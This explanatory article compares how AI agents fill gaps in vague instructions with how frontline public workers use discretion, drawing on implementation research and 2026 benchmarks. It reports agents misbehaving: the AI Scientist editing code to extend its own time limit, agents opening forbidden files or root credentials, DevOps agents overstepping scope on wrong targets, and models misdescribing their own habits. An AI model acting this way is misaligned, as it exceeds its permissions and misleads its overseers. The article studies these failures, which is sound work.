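# How AI agents fill the gaps when they turn high-level goals into actions

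## How an AI agent turns a goal into actions, and why it is compared with frontline workers

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a browser, a command line or an email account. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent takes a goal stated in ordinary words, plans the steps and carries them out by opening files, changing records and sending messages. People rarely spell out everything that matters when they set a goal, so the agent has to infer or guess the rest.

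Scholars of public administration have long studied a similar arrangement, in which a legislature or ministry adopts a broad policy and caseworkers, teachers and police officers turn it into decisions about particular people. The implementation gap is the difference between what those who set a policy or goal intended and what those who carry it out do.

### The agent and the software around it

The language model is only one component of an agent. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes the agent as a loop that calls the model repeatedly, with tools, memory and feedback from its environment. The harness is the software that runs this loop. It assembles the text the model receives at each turn (the context), runs the tool calls the model writes, and determines how the agent can reach the user. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* places the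 harness between the environment (the files, browsers and databases in which the agent acts) and the platform (the commercial or institutional channel that delivers the agent to its users).

The same model can behave quite differently in two harnesses. If a harness gives the model no way to ask a person a question during a task, the model has to guess or give up when an instruction is unclear. Many harnesses also condense the record of a long session to save space, which can remove a condition the user mentioned early on. United Nations University recommends evaluating the model and harness together, arguing that a modest model in a well-built harness can be more dependable than a strong model in a poor one.

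The operator is the person or organisation whose objective the agent is carrying out. Several parties could fit this description. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) distinguish the builders who make an agent, the deployers who put it to work in an organisation, and the users who give it tasks. When a city office deploys an agent and one of its managers types the instructions, the operator is the office, because the objective is the office's. The members of the public whose cases the agent handles are neither deployers nor users, although the decisions affect them.

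### From goal to action, step by step

Suppose a city housing office connects an agent to its case files, email account and list of available shelter places. On Monday a manager types one instruction: "Clear the backlog of shelter applications by Friday, neediest first."

The harness gives the model that sentence, along with any standing instructions from the office and a description of each tool. In Passi and Singh's account, the agent then interprets the goal, plans how to meet it and carries out the plan. The model decides that the goal is to clear a queue by a certain day, with some people taking priority over others. It breaks the goal into steps, perhaps to fetch every open application, score each one for need, sort the scores, match the top of the list to the available places and write to the applicants.

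Execution begins with a tool call, which is a request the model writes in a fixed format. For instance, the model might request a search for all applications with the status "open". The harness runs the search and adds the result to the context. The search might return 400 files, 90 of them without proof of income and a dozen that look like duplicates. The model reads this, revises the plan and writes the next call. This repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another call, or until the harness stops the loop because the agent has used up its allowed steps or reached an action that needs a person's approval.

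Passi and Singh call the space between what a user asks for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. Errors can occur both when the agent turns the goal into a plan and when it carries out the plan. It may misread the goal, assume something false, lose track of context or mishandle an unusual case. They recount an incident from the testing of the AI Scientist, a system that the software company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. The testers had limited the running time of each experiment. When experiments ran over the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend it instead of making the experiments faster, as the testers wanted. A time limit implies that whoever works under it may not change it, but nobody had thought to write that down.

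### What the housing instruction leaves open

An instruction is underspecified when it leaves open something that matters, so several actions would fit it. The agent's interpretive latitude is the range of those actions. The manager's ten-word instruction leaves a good deal of latitude.

| Left open | Actions that would fit the instruction |
|---|---|
| What counts as need | Rank by nights without shelter, by children in the household, by illness, by danger at home, or by the score on an old intake form |
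| Which records to trust | Follow the applicant's own account, the entry in the case system, or a hospital letter that contradicts both |
| What to do with an incomplete form | Reject it, defer it, fill the blank from another record, or write to the applicant |
| What "clear" means | Give every applicant a place or a refusal, move every file out of the queue, or decide only as many cases as there are free places |
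| What gives way if Friday is too soon | The deadline, the care spent on each file, or the order of need |
| When to consult the manager | Before starting, at each doubtful file, once at the end, or never |

Some of these gaps are facts that the office could supply in a minute, and others are preferences that it may never have formed. When neither the instruction nor the context settles the matter, the agent uses a default, which is whatever it does in that situation.

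The choices also affect one another. Rejecting incomplete forms is the quickest way to empty the queue, but this seemingly clerical rule can push some of the neediest applicants out of a ranking that was supposed to put them at the top, because a person who has lost a home may well have lost the papers too. The manager might not find out, since a final message that all 400 applications have been processed would be true under almost any combination of the choices in the table. Passi and Singh met the same difficulty during fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists were testing how well agents do routine analyses. Some agents appeared to finish the task, and only a closer review showed that the result came from a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference.

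The obvious safeguard is for the agent to ask permission. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it promised that the system would request permission before "actions of consequence". That helps with sending money or deleting a database, but less with an incomplete form, because the agent itself must first recognise that the form is consequential.

For this reason, Passi and Singh hold that users who delegate a task to an agent also delegate discretion, the judgement about how to do it. In law and public administration, discretion has a narrower meaning, the authority to choose among permitted actions, and an agent that is able to choose does not necessarily have that authority.

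### A programme that came apart in Oakland

Pressman and Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1984, first published in 1973) is the best-known study of how a goal goes astray between the people who set it and the results. It follows a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California. In 1965 Congress funded public works meant to create jobs for the long-term unemployed, most of whom belonged to racial minorities. The Economic Development Administration (EDA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, chose Oakland as its showcase, set aside $23 million and announced 3,000 jobs. The main project was an aircraft hangar, which the EDA would pay the city's port authority to build. The port would lease it to a company called World Airways, which would hire and train the unemployed.

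Money was available and hardly anyone opposed the idea, but the details caused problems. World Airways objected to any clause that would let the EDA take money back if hiring fell short, and agreed only to attach a hiring plan. In 1968 the port asked for nearly $5 million more for the hangar, and the EDA used the request as leverage over hiring before refusing it in 1969. The training scheme needed the consent of the company, the EDA, two other federal departments and a state agency, and one of the federal departments vetoed it after almost two years of review. The port did not award the architects' contracts until the middle of 1971. By then the project had created an estimated hundred or so jobs, few of which went to the people the programme was meant to help.

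Pressman and Wildavsky found that the causes "were of a prosaic and everyday character" rather than the work of a villain (quoted in O'Toole, 2011, *The EDA in Oakland*). A great many participants had to give approval, and participants had to keep their agreements after making them. They called this the complexity of joint action and supported it with arithmetic. If a programme needs n separate approvals, each with the same independent probability p, the chance of getting them all is p to the power of n. With thirty approvals at 95 per cent each, that is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 21 per cent, so the programme will probably fail even though each participant is very likely to agree.

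The book's arithmetic has held up less well than its story. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for the probabilities and showed that the conclusion depends on the assumptions. For example, approvals are seldom independent, because officials who have already agreed tend to press the others to agree. O'Toole also doubts the book's claim to have opened a new field, because a lot of earlier work in public administration was relevant to the same problem.

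Even the size of the failure was disputed. Miernyk (1977), in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*, reports that the mayor of Oakland wrote to the *New York Times* to protest that a new marine terminal and an industrial park had created more than 5,000 jobs, about 40 per cent of them for minority workers. Miernyk could not settle the dispute because the employment figures covered five counties. He also describes a problem that began well before the projects were approved. They were supposed to stimulate growth, be financially sound and employ people who mostly lacked the skills for the planned jobs, and a project that did well on one of these counts could easily do badly on another. The Oakland case still supports a fairly modest finding, that general agreement on a goal determines very little of what the people who carry it out will do. Hupe (2011), in *The thesis of incongruent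 implementation*, describes how several research communities have since looked for the variables that come between a government's intentions and its performance.

### Lipsky's frontline workers

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) studied public employees who deal with citizens directly and have substantial discretion in their work, such as teachers, police officers, social workers, judges, and clerks in welfare and housing offices. He argued that their decisions, their routines and the methods they invent to cope with uncertainty and pressure effectively become the policy they are carrying out. For a family applying for public housing, for example, the policy is in effect what the clerk handling the application does.

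Frontline workers' discretion has limits. Politicians and senior officials set benefit levels and eligibility categories, and some jobs, such as traffic duty, involve little choice. But Lipsky thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to reduce discretion severely in most of this work. The situations are too complicated for a script, and no one can give a police officer instructions for every hostile encounter. The public also wants a human response to the particular case, such as a teacher noticing what is unusual about a child. Discretion also supports the workers' self-respect and encourages clients to believe that the worker can help them.

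More rules do not reliably help. Lipsky observed that welfare regulations were encyclopedic and always changing, so staff could only apply them selectively, and choosing which ones to apply was itself a form of discretion.

How workers use this freedom depends a great deal on their caseload. They are supposed to respond to each person individually but only have time to treat people as members of categories, so they develop shortcuts, many of which their managers never approved. Some shortcuts are benign ways of treating many people tolerably well, while others amount to favouritism or stereotyping.

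One of Lipsky's cases resembles the shelter backlog. In December 1968, under pressure from the federal housing department, the Boston Housing Authority adopted a rule to racially integrate its housing projects. Staff could offer an applicant places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and an applicant who refused went to the bottom of the waiting list. The rule was meant to remove employees' discretion. Many of them disliked sending applicants to projects where the applicants did not want to live, and they worried most about the elderly, poor white tenants whom the authority had traditionally favoured. So they interpreted the rule's exceptions generously and told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies. Files went missing, and staff could help an applicant by finding the right one. Project managers failed to report vacancies to the central office. Everyone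 had too many applications to handle for proper controls to be feasible, and the integration plan failed.

A departure from the rules can also go the other way and anticipate a later change in policy. Hospitals run by the Veterans Administration could treat outpatients only if they were awaiting admission. Doctors put large numbers of patients on the pre-admission list, but very few were ever admitted. Lipsky inferred that the doctors were treating people as they thought best while pretending that they were awaiting admission, and later events support him. When the administration finally allowed outpatient care, one hospital took 148 patients into the new programme in five months. Over the same period its pre-admission list fell from 122 to 73, and 51 patients moved directly from the list to the programme.

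### Two questions about agents

Lipsky wrote in 1980 that society was not prepared to leave decisions about people to machines. The housing office in the example has partly done so. Its agent applies a general instruction to one file after another, faster than anyone is likely to check, and decides for itself whatever the instruction leaves out. Unlike the Boston staff, it has no old clientele to protect, but it has its own defaults.

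Do agents recreate an implementation gap, and if so, does it moderate the operator's objective or distort it? Moderation means that the agent pursues the objective in the intended direction but less far. Distortion is either displacement, where the result departs from the objective in another direction and in the same way each time, or scatter, where it departs differently each time.

In the housing office, an agent moderates the goal if it places the clearest urgent cases by Friday and leaves the doubtful ones for staff. It displaces the goal if it always puts complete forms ahead of incomplete ones, because the shelter places then go to people with good paperwork. The result is scatter if the agent ranks the same files by nights without shelter on one run and by number of children on the next.

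An observer would have to give the agent the same files several times to tell displacement from scatter. Recognising moderation requires a clear idea of what the office meant by "neediest", which may be harder to get. Lipsky counted ambiguous goals among the ordinary conditions of frontline work. If the office never decided how to weigh a sick man against a family with children, the agent has no intended ranking to depart from, and whatever ranking it produces becomes the office's policy by default.

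## What instructions leave out, and when agents ask

The agent might be able to fill some of the gaps in the manager's instruction to clear the shelter backlog by reading the office's files, which may include a rule on incomplete forms. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) allows for this by defining a request as underspecified when the request and the available context together do not determine the sequence of actions the user intended. A request with two possible readings is not underspecified if the context shows which one the user meant, so the same instruction can be complete in one office and underspecified in another.

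The definition assumes that the user had a particular sequence of actions in mind, but the shelter manager may not have. Experimenters avoid this problem by writing a complete instruction, removing part of it, and judging the agent against the complete version. Their results therefore measure how well agents recover an existing intention, and are a poor guide to cases in which the operator had not yet decided what to do.

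### Ambiguous and missing information

Part of an instruction can be missing, or it can be ambiguous, with several reasonable readings. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines this distinction with three types of information. The goal is the final state or product the user wants. The context is what the agent needs to produce it, such as the right source and the way to submit the result. The constraints are limits on how the agent may work, including what it may open and what it must get approval for. The examples below come from three of its tasks.

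| Type of information | Complete instruction | Ambiguous version | Missing version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Count the lines in this file and submit the number | Pick a suitable summary of this file | The file is at this location (and no request follows) |
| Context | Write the sales report from the one authoritative source and submit it in a given format | Write the sales report from the available sources | Write the sales report, with no word on which source to use or how to submit it |
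| Constraint | Find three meeting slots, and do not open protected profiles or validation files | Find three meeting slots, avoid clearly secret material, and decide whether a nearby profile is needed | Find three meeting slots |

A message that names a file but requests nothing is clearly unfinished, while a request for three meeting slots looks complete even if the user forgot to mention that some files are off limits.

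Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, divide context further into inputs (where the data are) and background knowledge (who "the team" is). They also test whether a gap matters in practice by giving agents the incomplete instruction several times. They call a gap outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if the results vary, and benign if the agents reliably work out what was missing. Of the 100 incomplete programming tasks in their final collection, 35 were benign, so a gap in the instruction is quite often harmless.

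### The same 48 tasks with and without full information

Huang and colleagues adapted 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and reporting on access logs, from two existing collections of test tasks (28 from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 20 from Harness-Bench). For each task they prepared a full instruction and six incomplete variants, which GPT-5.6 Sol drafted and they reviewed. They then ran five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw), three times per instruction, for a total of 20,160 runs.

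An automatic checker marked each run on completion and compliance, and a run succeeded only if it met both. Completion meant the agent produced the required result by the required steps. Compliance meant it kept to the constraints in the full instruction, including any missing from the version it was given. If an agent asked a question, nobody answered, and the checker scored the run as it stood.

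| Instruction | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

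When the goal had gaps, agents mostly left the work unfinished. Part of the fall in success is an artefact of the design, because an agent that sensibly stopped to ask what to do was counted as failing. To allow for this, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run containing a question with the same system's average on the full instruction, as if the user had answered completely. This raises estimated success with a missing goal from 12.5% to 36.6%, above the 31.6% estimated for an ambiguous goal, because agents asked much more often when the goal was missing. Even so, about two thirds of the runs with no goal contained no question.

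Agents used more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) when the context was ambiguous, averaging 181,000 per run compared with 107,000 when they had full information. They were probably locating and comparing possible sources, but they still succeeded less often than with full information.

When instructions left out constraints, agents finished as often as they did with full instructions, but every run that finished had broken a limit. An operator who checks only the final output may never notice. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote byte-for-byte identical access-log reports in twelve runs of one task, some with full constraints and some with ambiguous ones. In several of those runs, it had also opened security material that the full instruction prohibited it from opening.

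The repeated runs give a first indication of how regular the failures are. With an ambiguous goal, 39.7% of the combinations of task, model and harness succeeded at least once in three attempts, but only 10.8% succeeded all three times. With full instructions, the figures were 85.0% and 67.0%, so vagueness about the goal made success much less repeatable. With missing constraints, only 8.5% of the combinations complied even once, and the rest broke a limit on every attempt. These results suggest that agents vary from one attempt to the next when the goal is ambiguous, but err consistently in the same direction when limits are unstated. However, pass-or-fail marks are a crude way to tell whether two outcomes differ.

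### Scoring an agent against an unstated limit

One objection to the 0.0% is that an agent could pass only by luck. In the meeting task, the full instruction forbids the agent from opening protected profiles and validation files, and the descriptions of the two relevant tools warn that they expose private data and are not needed. The version with missing constraints drops the prohibition and the warnings, and tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that follows this instruction then fails because it opened the material. The guidelines for writing the other tasks allowed similar wording.

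An employee who followed such an instruction could reasonably defend doing so, and Pu and colleagues might well have discarded the task. They removed cases from their collection where a deletion left a different but sensible request. For instance, "find all users aged 18 to 34" can become "find all users", and an agent that returns every user has fulfilled that request.

Still, private data are just as exposed whoever is to blame. An operator needs to know what will happen if somebody forgets to mention a limit, and the score shows this, at least for a workspace where researchers had planted tempting tools. Research on the implementation gap similarly compares results with intentions without first establishing that the frontline worker could have known those intentions.

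The agents kept to limits very well when they had them, so the score cannot show that they were reckless. Huang and colleagues examined GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness on 33 tasks whose versions all offered the same types of restricted tool. The model exposed sensitive data in none of 99 runs with full instructions, in 56 with ambiguous constraints and in 98 with missing ones.

A fairer test of judgement would use a limit that a competent worker could infer. The ambiguous version comes closer because it keeps a general ban on clearly secret material. Compliance was 46.6%, though here too the tool descriptions presented the forbidden files as part of submitting the work. Some evidence also comes from a task with missing constraints, which asks the agent to create a storage bucket, a kind of online folder. With the full instruction, GLM-5.3 in Codex created the bucket in all three runs without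 reading any credentials. Without the prohibition, it read a file of root credentials, which normally give complete control of an account, in all three runs, though it plainly did not need them. This broke no instruction, unlike the breaches of stated limits that other researchers have recorded, but a careful administrator would still have left the file alone.

### Acting on the wrong target

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which a wrong guess does immediate damage. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, covers DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. It has 69 families of tasks, such as deleting stale code branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each family is based on a documented incident, security flaw or known tool behaviour.

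They kept the environment and the correct action fixed and varied the wording along three axes:

- Intent clarity has four levels, from an explicit statement of the action to wording with most of the context stripped out.
- Target certainty also has four levels, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- Blast radius, meaning how far a mistake would spread, has two levels. The operation takes place either in a contained, low-impact setting or in a shared or production system, where a mistake would affect others and nobody could undo it.

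That gives 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all.

The models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, which are both small, and DeepSeek-v4. All three ran in the OpenCode harness. Haiku also ran in Claude Code and Codex-5.1-mini in Codex, their makers' own harnesses, for a total of five configurations. The agents could act without approval. After each run, a script compared the system with its earlier state and recorded whether the agent had performed the intended action, whether it had touched a wrong object and whether it had gone further than necessary. A run was a safe success if the agent performed the intended action without either of those faults.

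The clarity of the target mattered most. Among runs in which the agent acted, safe success fell from 67.9% when the instruction named a unique target to 8.6% when the target was least clear, while actions on a wrong object rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Stating the intent less clearly reduced safe success by a smaller amount, from 50.9% to 29.4%. Ji and colleagues found that the agents had picked a plausible object from their surroundings and acted without confirming it, rather than mishandling their tools.

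The paper's abstract reports that 55.8 to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary, but this counts only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0 to 46.3%. Haiku in Claude Code and DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode both overstepped in about 56% of the runs in which they acted. Across all runs, Haiku overstepped less often (27.0% against 46.3%), mainly because it acted in about 48% of its runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 83%. Haiku also had a lower rate of safe success, at 21.4% of all runs against 36.8% for DeepSeek-v4.

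How often agents went further than necessary also depended on what they were working on. They did so in 14 to 38% of runs when the task concerned one bounded object, such as a branch or a build file. The rate rose to 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring, where a change to a shared setting affects everything that relies on it.

All of these rates come from simplified systems and from agents working without human approval, and larger or newer models may well do better. The comparisons between wordings are more reliable than the rates because only the wording changed.

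The share of runs in which agents asked a question also rose steadily as the target became less certain, but it did not rise steadily as the intent became vaguer. For Haiku in Claude Code, it went from 30.2% at the clearest level of intent to 63.1% at the third, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent looking at four branches can ask which one the user means, but has nothing definite to ask about when the purpose is vague. The results on missing goals fit this explanation if agents ask when something is obviously missing, as it is when the user gives only a file name, but not when the user gives a vague sentence that can still pass for an instruction.

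### When a question is worth its cost

Questions interrupt people, so an agent that asked about every gap would be of little use. The usual approach is to weigh the burden of a question against the benefit of its answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, trace this approach to Horvitz's 1999 work on when software should act by itself and when it should involve the user. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) applies it to language models, valuing a question by the improvement its answer makes possible.

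In the simplest case, let p be the probability that the agent's best guess is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of asking. Guessing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. Asking costs c and, if the user answers correctly, removes the risk. The agent should therefore ask when

(1 − p) × L > c.

Suppose that p, the probability that the agent's guess is right, is 0.8, and c, the loss from asking, is 5. If a wrong guess means a loss of 100, the expected loss from guessing is 0.2 × 100 = 20, which is more than 5, so the agent should ask. If a wrong guess means a loss of 10, the expected loss is only 2, so the agent should guess. The agent is equally unsure in both cases but should act differently because the stakes differ. Asking and guessing are equally good when a wrong guess means a loss of 25.

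The blast-radius axis comes close to testing this because it raises L without changing the operation. Under the rule, agents should act less often in a production system than in a contained one, but they acted in 65.5% of low-impact runs and 64.0% of high-impact runs. Outright refusals rose from 0.5% to 1.0%.

This comparison calls for some caution because the axis has only two levels and the average includes instructions that named the target exactly, where acting may be right at any stakes. But only about 43% of the agents' actions were safe successes at either level. If every other action counts as a wrong guess, 1 − p is 0.57, and asking is better whenever a mistake would be more than about 1.75 times as bad as having to ask. With the least certain targets, the ratio falls to 1.1. The true thresholds are somewhat higher, because some of those failures were overly broad commands on the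 correct target, which a question might not have prevented. Even so, an irreversible mistake in a shared production system is surely more than twice as bad as having to send a short message.

An agent did ask less often when the prompt said to limit interruptions. Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 300 runs with different descriptions of the user. The model asked 266 questions when the prompt described a supervisor sitting beside it and waiting to help, and 124 when the prompt described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. With fewer than half the questions, it kept about two thirds of the benefit (a gain of 16.7 percentage points in partial progress on the tasks, against 25.6), so it had mostly dropped the less useful ones. The blast-radius experiment used different models, and an explicit instruction about when to interrupt is a much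 stronger cue than a mention of production. Still, the two results suggest that an operator who wants caution about damaging mistakes should ask for it directly.

Real decisions involve more than guessing and asking. An agent can also search for the answer, or carry on with other parts of the task while it waits. Wang and colleagues model all of these. Let r be the probability that the answer is somewhere in the records, and a the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

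r × a × (1 − a)^k / (1 − r + r × (1 − a)^k).

If r and a are both one half, the first search has a 25% chance of success, the second 17% and the third 10%. Each failure makes it more likely that the answer is not in the records, so at some point the agent should stop looking and ask.

They also found that an agent with other work to do can do better by asking earlier, because the person can reply while the work continues. When several agents share one person, whether an agent should ask depends on the whole queue, since a question it could have answered by searching may delay one that only the person can answer. In 864 simulated cases, their method for coordinating the agents cost 18 to 31% less on average than three common rules for when to ask. But the model assumes that the relevant probabilities are known to the system and that people always answer correctly. The simple rule also relies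 on an accurate probability, so it doesn't help an agent that hasn't noticed it is guessing, or that puts p at 0.99 when the true figure is 0.4.

### Asking, stating an assumption or carrying on

An agent that meets a gap can ask, or it can choose an interpretation and tell the user about it, or it can choose one silently. Pu and colleagues measured how much asking helps. They deleted one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks, producing 285 incomplete tasks, and gave agents a tool for putting questions to a simulated user who knew the missing details. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every task with full information, 47% with the details missing and 78% when it could also ask. (A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.)

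Some models asked much more often than others. On the same tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs and its score rose from 42% to 74%, while Gemini 3 Flash asked in half and its score rose from 44% to 65%. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair code, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and its score rose from 69% to 91%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The rate can also vary by task for a single model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of runs on MCP-Atlas but only 11% on SWE-Bench Pro.

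Asking more questions generally led to more success, though each question helped less. A second model acting as judge found that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessarily in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything. Replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make confident mistakes, while deleting the detail sometimes led them to notice that something was missing.

*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked at everyday requests that may have several reasonable approaches. For example, when given a question about how to limit a child's tablet use, Claude asked which device the child had, while GPT gave instructions for several. The researchers ran 18 models three times on 86 such tasks, with a simulated user, and classified how each model handled the first important missing fact. Most GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, though some smaller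 ones did not. Qwen and Google's models more often filled the gap without mentioning it. If an itinerary assumes a car without saying so, a traveller who doesn't have one might book a hotel based on it.

A model's description of its usual behavior is a poor guide to what it does. In a questionnaire, 14 of the models chose "proceeds with flagged assumptions" in 62.1% of their answers about missing information, but they did so in 35.5% of the relevant cases. In 91.4% of their answers, they described themselves as asking the user questions both before and after giving a first result, but they did this in 15.9% of cases.

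Omissions are even more common in long research tasks. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied deep research agents, which search the web and scientific papers and write long reports with citations. The team first collected two weeks of queries from three junior researchers, who kept rephrasing each question until they got a satisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query included information missing from the first, usually the scope of the question, a technical term or a preference about the answer. The team then removed the same kinds of information from queries in three benchmarks and gave the edited queries to DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools.

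With all of these details removed, the answers met the original need 26 to 65% less well, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Their citations were no less accurate, and a reader can't tell from such a report that it answers a different question. One full query was about a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without mention of the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

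On ResearchQA, one of the three benchmarks, 74 to 93% of the agents' answers to the least detailed queries showed no sign that the agent had noticed a gap in the query. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 18.1% of cases, Tongyi DeepResearch in 1.2% and DR Tulu in 0.2%.

In three of the four types of incomplete query, answers lost more quality when the agent stated an assumption than when it noticed no gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents tend to mention serious gaps, so the two groups of queries probably differ in difficulty. A stated assumption still helps the reader of a report see what went wrong and start again, but it helps less if the agent has already deleted a branch of code.

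Telling a model to handle missing information differently may not be enough. Song and colleagues instructed two Gemma models to use whichever way of handling it they used least. Use of that approach rose from 1.6% to 11.6% in the larger model and stayed at 1.6% in the smaller, although a similar instruction to use decorative symbols worked almost every time. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models with prompting alone either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes the problem to training, which mainly teaches models to answer questions and teaches them little about when to ask one.

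Training models specifically to ask questions looks more promising. Li and colleagues reward a model's question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. *CLEAT* (2026), which uses another method, reports an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. It judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of cases across both vague and complete instructions. The second figure matters as much as the first, because an agent that always asks would score perfectly on vague instructions alone.

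### How far the harness decides

How often an agent asks depends on both the model and the harness. In the OpenCode harness, Ji and colleagues found that Haiku asked in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in the Codex harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run without finishing the task or asking a question. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by presenting it as an explicit action, although they did not test this separately.

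Huang and colleagues found that how often agents asked questions varied more between harnesses than between models. On average, agents asked in 26.6% of incomplete tasks in NullClaw and in 8.5 to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. Codex was one of those three, so a harness that encourages questions with one model and set of tasks may not do so with another. The harness's effect on success also depended on the model. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success on incomplete instructions by 8.6 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

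Giving agents an explicit tool for asking questions doesn't guarantee that they will use it, either. Every agent in the experiments by Pu and colleagues had one, but Gemini 3 Flash never used it when repairing code. Such a tool also helps little when nobody has mentioned a constraint, because the agent sees nothing to ask about. Huang and colleagues estimate that if users had fully answered every question agents asked in the runs with missing constraints, the success rate would have risen from zero to 3.2%.

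## Where an agent's defaults and guesses come from

An agent that meets a gap and doesn't ask about it has to fill it with something. A good guess depends on how well each possible meaning fits the words, and on how likely people are to want that thing in the first place. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, combines the two:

P(intent | instruction) ∝ P(instruction | intent) × P(intent)

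The left side is the probability that the operator has a particular intention, given the instruction. P(instruction | intent) is the probability that someone with that intention would use those words, and P(intent) is the probability of the intention before anyone has read the words. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the probability of each intention is its product divided by the sum of the products for all the intentions.

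For a language model, P(intent) is the learned prior, meaning the expectations about what people usually want that it acquired in training, before it receives the instruction. The formula is a standard for judging guesses, and a model may well produce its guesses without calculating anything like it.

### Two readings of "remove the old branches"

Suppose an operator tells a coding agent to "remove the old branches" from a project. A branch is a separate line of work on the project's code. "Old" could mean branches whose changes the team has already merged into the main version, or branches that nobody has touched for six months. Assume the words fit both readings equally well, and the learned prior is 0.9 for merged branches and 0.1 for untouched ones.

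| Reading | Fit with the words | Learned prior | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged branches | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.9 |
| Untouched branches | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.1 |

When an instruction fits two readings equally well, its wording gives the agent no evidence about which one the operator meant, so the agent's guess comes entirely from training.

Suppose this operator means each reading half the time. An agent that always takes the likelier reading is then wrong half the time, and its mistake is always to delete merged branches when the operator wanted the untouched ones deleted. If the prior is accurate across all operators, the same habit is wrong for only 10% of requests. A default can therefore do very well in a developer's tests but no better than chance for one customer.

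Picking at random would not help. An agent that chose merged branches 90% of the time and untouched ones 10% of the time would still be wrong in half of the cases, with 45 errors per hundred requests one way and 5 the other. Knowing the operator's habits would not improve the guess either, but it would lower the agent's confidence from 90% to 50%. If an agent should ask whenever the expected harm from guessing exceeds the harm of interrupting, then at 90% confidence it asks only when a mistake would be more than ten times as bad as the interruption. At 50%, it asks when a mistake would be more than twice as bad. An agent using the general prior therefore fails to ask when it should if a mistake would be between two and ten times as bad as the interruption.

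The agent begins to infer what this particular operator means when it uses evidence specific to that operator. Suppose it finds that the team cleared out untouched branches last spring, and that such a record is nine times as likely if the operator means untouched branches as it is under the other reading, which has a prior of 0.9. Multiplying each prior by its relative likelihood gives 0.9 × 1 and 0.1 × 9, so even evidence this strong only makes the two readings equally likely. One way to tell inference from a default is to give an agent the same instruction in two workplaces whose records support different readings. If the agent acts the same way in both, it is applying a default.

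Language models often settle on one reading of an unclear task. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B short programming tasks with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions. They requested each program up to 25 times and treated two programs as sharing a reading if they gave the same results on every test input. On altered versions of MBPP, a collection of simple Python problems, ten programs in a row behaved identically in 50.3 to 73.0% of tasks. With 25 programs the range fell to 23.8 to 61.6%, so some of the apparent agreement at ten came from stopping early.

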